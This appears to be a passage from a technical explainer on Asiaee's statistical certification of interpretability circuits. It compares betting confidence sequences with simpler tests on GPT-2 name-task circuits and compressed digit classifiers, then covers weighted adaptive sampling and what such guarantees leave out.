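Asiaee used both methods on circuits for the name task in GPT-2 small. Each test copied a circuit's clean activations into a corrupted run and recorded the recovery score, clipped to between 0 and 1. Certifying a recovery of 0.90 meant testing until the whole interval was at or above 0.90, with a limit of 2,000 tests.

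| Circuit | Estimated recovery | Tests to certify 0.90, simpler method | Tests to certify 0.90, betting | Tests to certify 0.95, betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | Over 2,000 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 heads | 0.959 | Over 2,000 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 heads | 0.970 | 1,973 | 104 | 413 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 1,875 | 102 | 357 |

The choice of statistical method mattered far more than the choice of circuit. The three-head circuit contains only the name movers, yet it reached 0.90 almost as quickly as the largest one. We would expect this from denoising, since the clean outputs of the name movers already contain the right name. The certificate for 13 heads is therefore good evidence that restoring them is enough, but not that the ten heads that aren't name movers are needed.

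Clipping the scores at 100% also changes what the average means. If a circuit recovers 140% of the behaviour on half of the prompts and 60% on the other half, the ordinary average is 100%, while the clipped average is 80%.

Asiaee also ran the swap test on several compressed versions of the handwritten-digit classifier, including the pruned copy that kept 256 of 512 units. Another version, which merged the 512 units into 256 using learned linear maps, agreed with the original on 98.4% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. At the lower rate, the betting method certified 90% agreement after 93 tests. At the higher rate, neither method could certify 90% agreement for any of the compressed networks.

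The comparison between compression methods also depended on the swap rate. The merged network and the pruned copy were less than a percentage point apart at 10%, but the pruned copy was 13 points better at 50%. The measure of disagreement also began to matter at that rate. In another test, agreement was 67.4% when Asiaee counted changed answers and 57.8% with a clipped KL divergence, and the confidence sequences did not overlap.

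### Sampling more often where failures are likely

Checking results early can change when an experiment stops, but not which interventions it tests. An adaptive experiment can also change the interventions, for example by testing more of the kinds that have already caused failures. The plain average of the results then estimates a different quantity, but weighting each result can correct for this.

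Let $\Pi$ be the original intervention distribution and $\tilde q_t$ the distribution that the researcher prefers for test $t$. Asiaee draws the intervention from a mixture of the two and gives its score a weight:

$$q_t = (1-\alpha)\,\Pi + \alpha\,\tilde q_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{\Pi(I_t)}{q_t(I_t)}, \qquad \hat\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t Y_t.$$

If the researcher draws an intervention three times as often as it would occur under $\Pi$, it gets a weight of one third. Because the mixture includes some of $\Pi$, no weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, so a few rare draws can't dominate the average.

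Suppose that 20% of the interventions under $\Pi$ are large swaps and 80% are small ones. The researcher suspects the large swaps, so $\tilde q$ always chooses a large one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the mixture draws large swaps with probability $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.6$ and small ones with probability 0.4.

| Swap | Share under $\Pi$ | Share in the experiment | Weight | Tests | Failures | Weighted failures |
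|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1/3 | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Small | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 40 | 2 | 4 |

The unweighted failure rate is $32/100 = 32\%$, and the weighted estimate is $14/100 = 14\%$. Large swaps failed 50% of the time and small ones 5% of the time, so the rate under $\Pi$ is $0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.14$, which matches the weighted estimate.

The researcher can use all earlier results to choose $\tilde q_t$, as long as they choose it before obtaining the next score. The weighted estimate is then correct on average, and the confidence sequences remain valid after an adjustment for the largest possible weight.

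A sampling method can give valid estimates without reducing the number of tests needed. For the pruned network at the 10% swap rate, certifying 90% agreement took 64 tests with ordinary sampling and 131 with a mixture that favoured units with large outgoing weights. Agreement is weaker evidence under the mixture, because the calculation has to allow for a failure that counts more than once. Asiaee calls sampling from the mixture adaptive, but the preferred distribution was fixed in advance, so the plan was static in the sense used here.

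Asiaee also tried updating the preferred distribution from past failures, and compared all three sampling methods on two tasks. The table gives the median number of tests over five runs.

| Task | Ordinary sampling | Fixed preference | Updated from failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that a poor network agrees less than 70% of the time | 88 | 201 | 118 |
| Show that a borderline network agrees at least 90% of the time | 1,217 | 1,708 | 3,800 |

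On the first task, updating the preference worked better than keeping it fixed, and it beat ordinary sampling in three of the five runs. But ordinary sampling had the lower median, so the evidence that adaptive sampling finds failures faster is weak. The poor network disagreed with the original on about 45% of ordinary tests, which left little to gain from searching for failures. A rare failure would test the method better.

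### What the guarantees leave out

The guarantees concern averages, so they provide little information about rare failures. If an intervention causes a failure once in 1,000 tests, a fixed plan of 738 tests has a 48% chance of finding none. A network that passes all 738 tests could still fail about 0.4% of the time, and those failures might all involve one kind of prompt.

They also apply to a claim the researcher specified before the tests. If an adaptive search chose the circuit using a set of prompts, an interval computed from the same prompts is too optimistic unless it accounts for the search. A simple solution is to search adaptively on one set of prompts, then freeze the circuit and measure it on new prompts with a fixed plan. The 738-test calculation is valid for that second stage, however complicated the search was.

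Asiaee stresses that a certificate doesn't establish whether the score and the intervention distribution capture the mechanism. For example, a learned direction that works only through a dormant pathway could pass every interchange test and receive a very narrow interval close to 1. More tests would narrow the interval further without revealing the pathway. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* draws the same distinction between estimation error, which more data can reduce, and cases where several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
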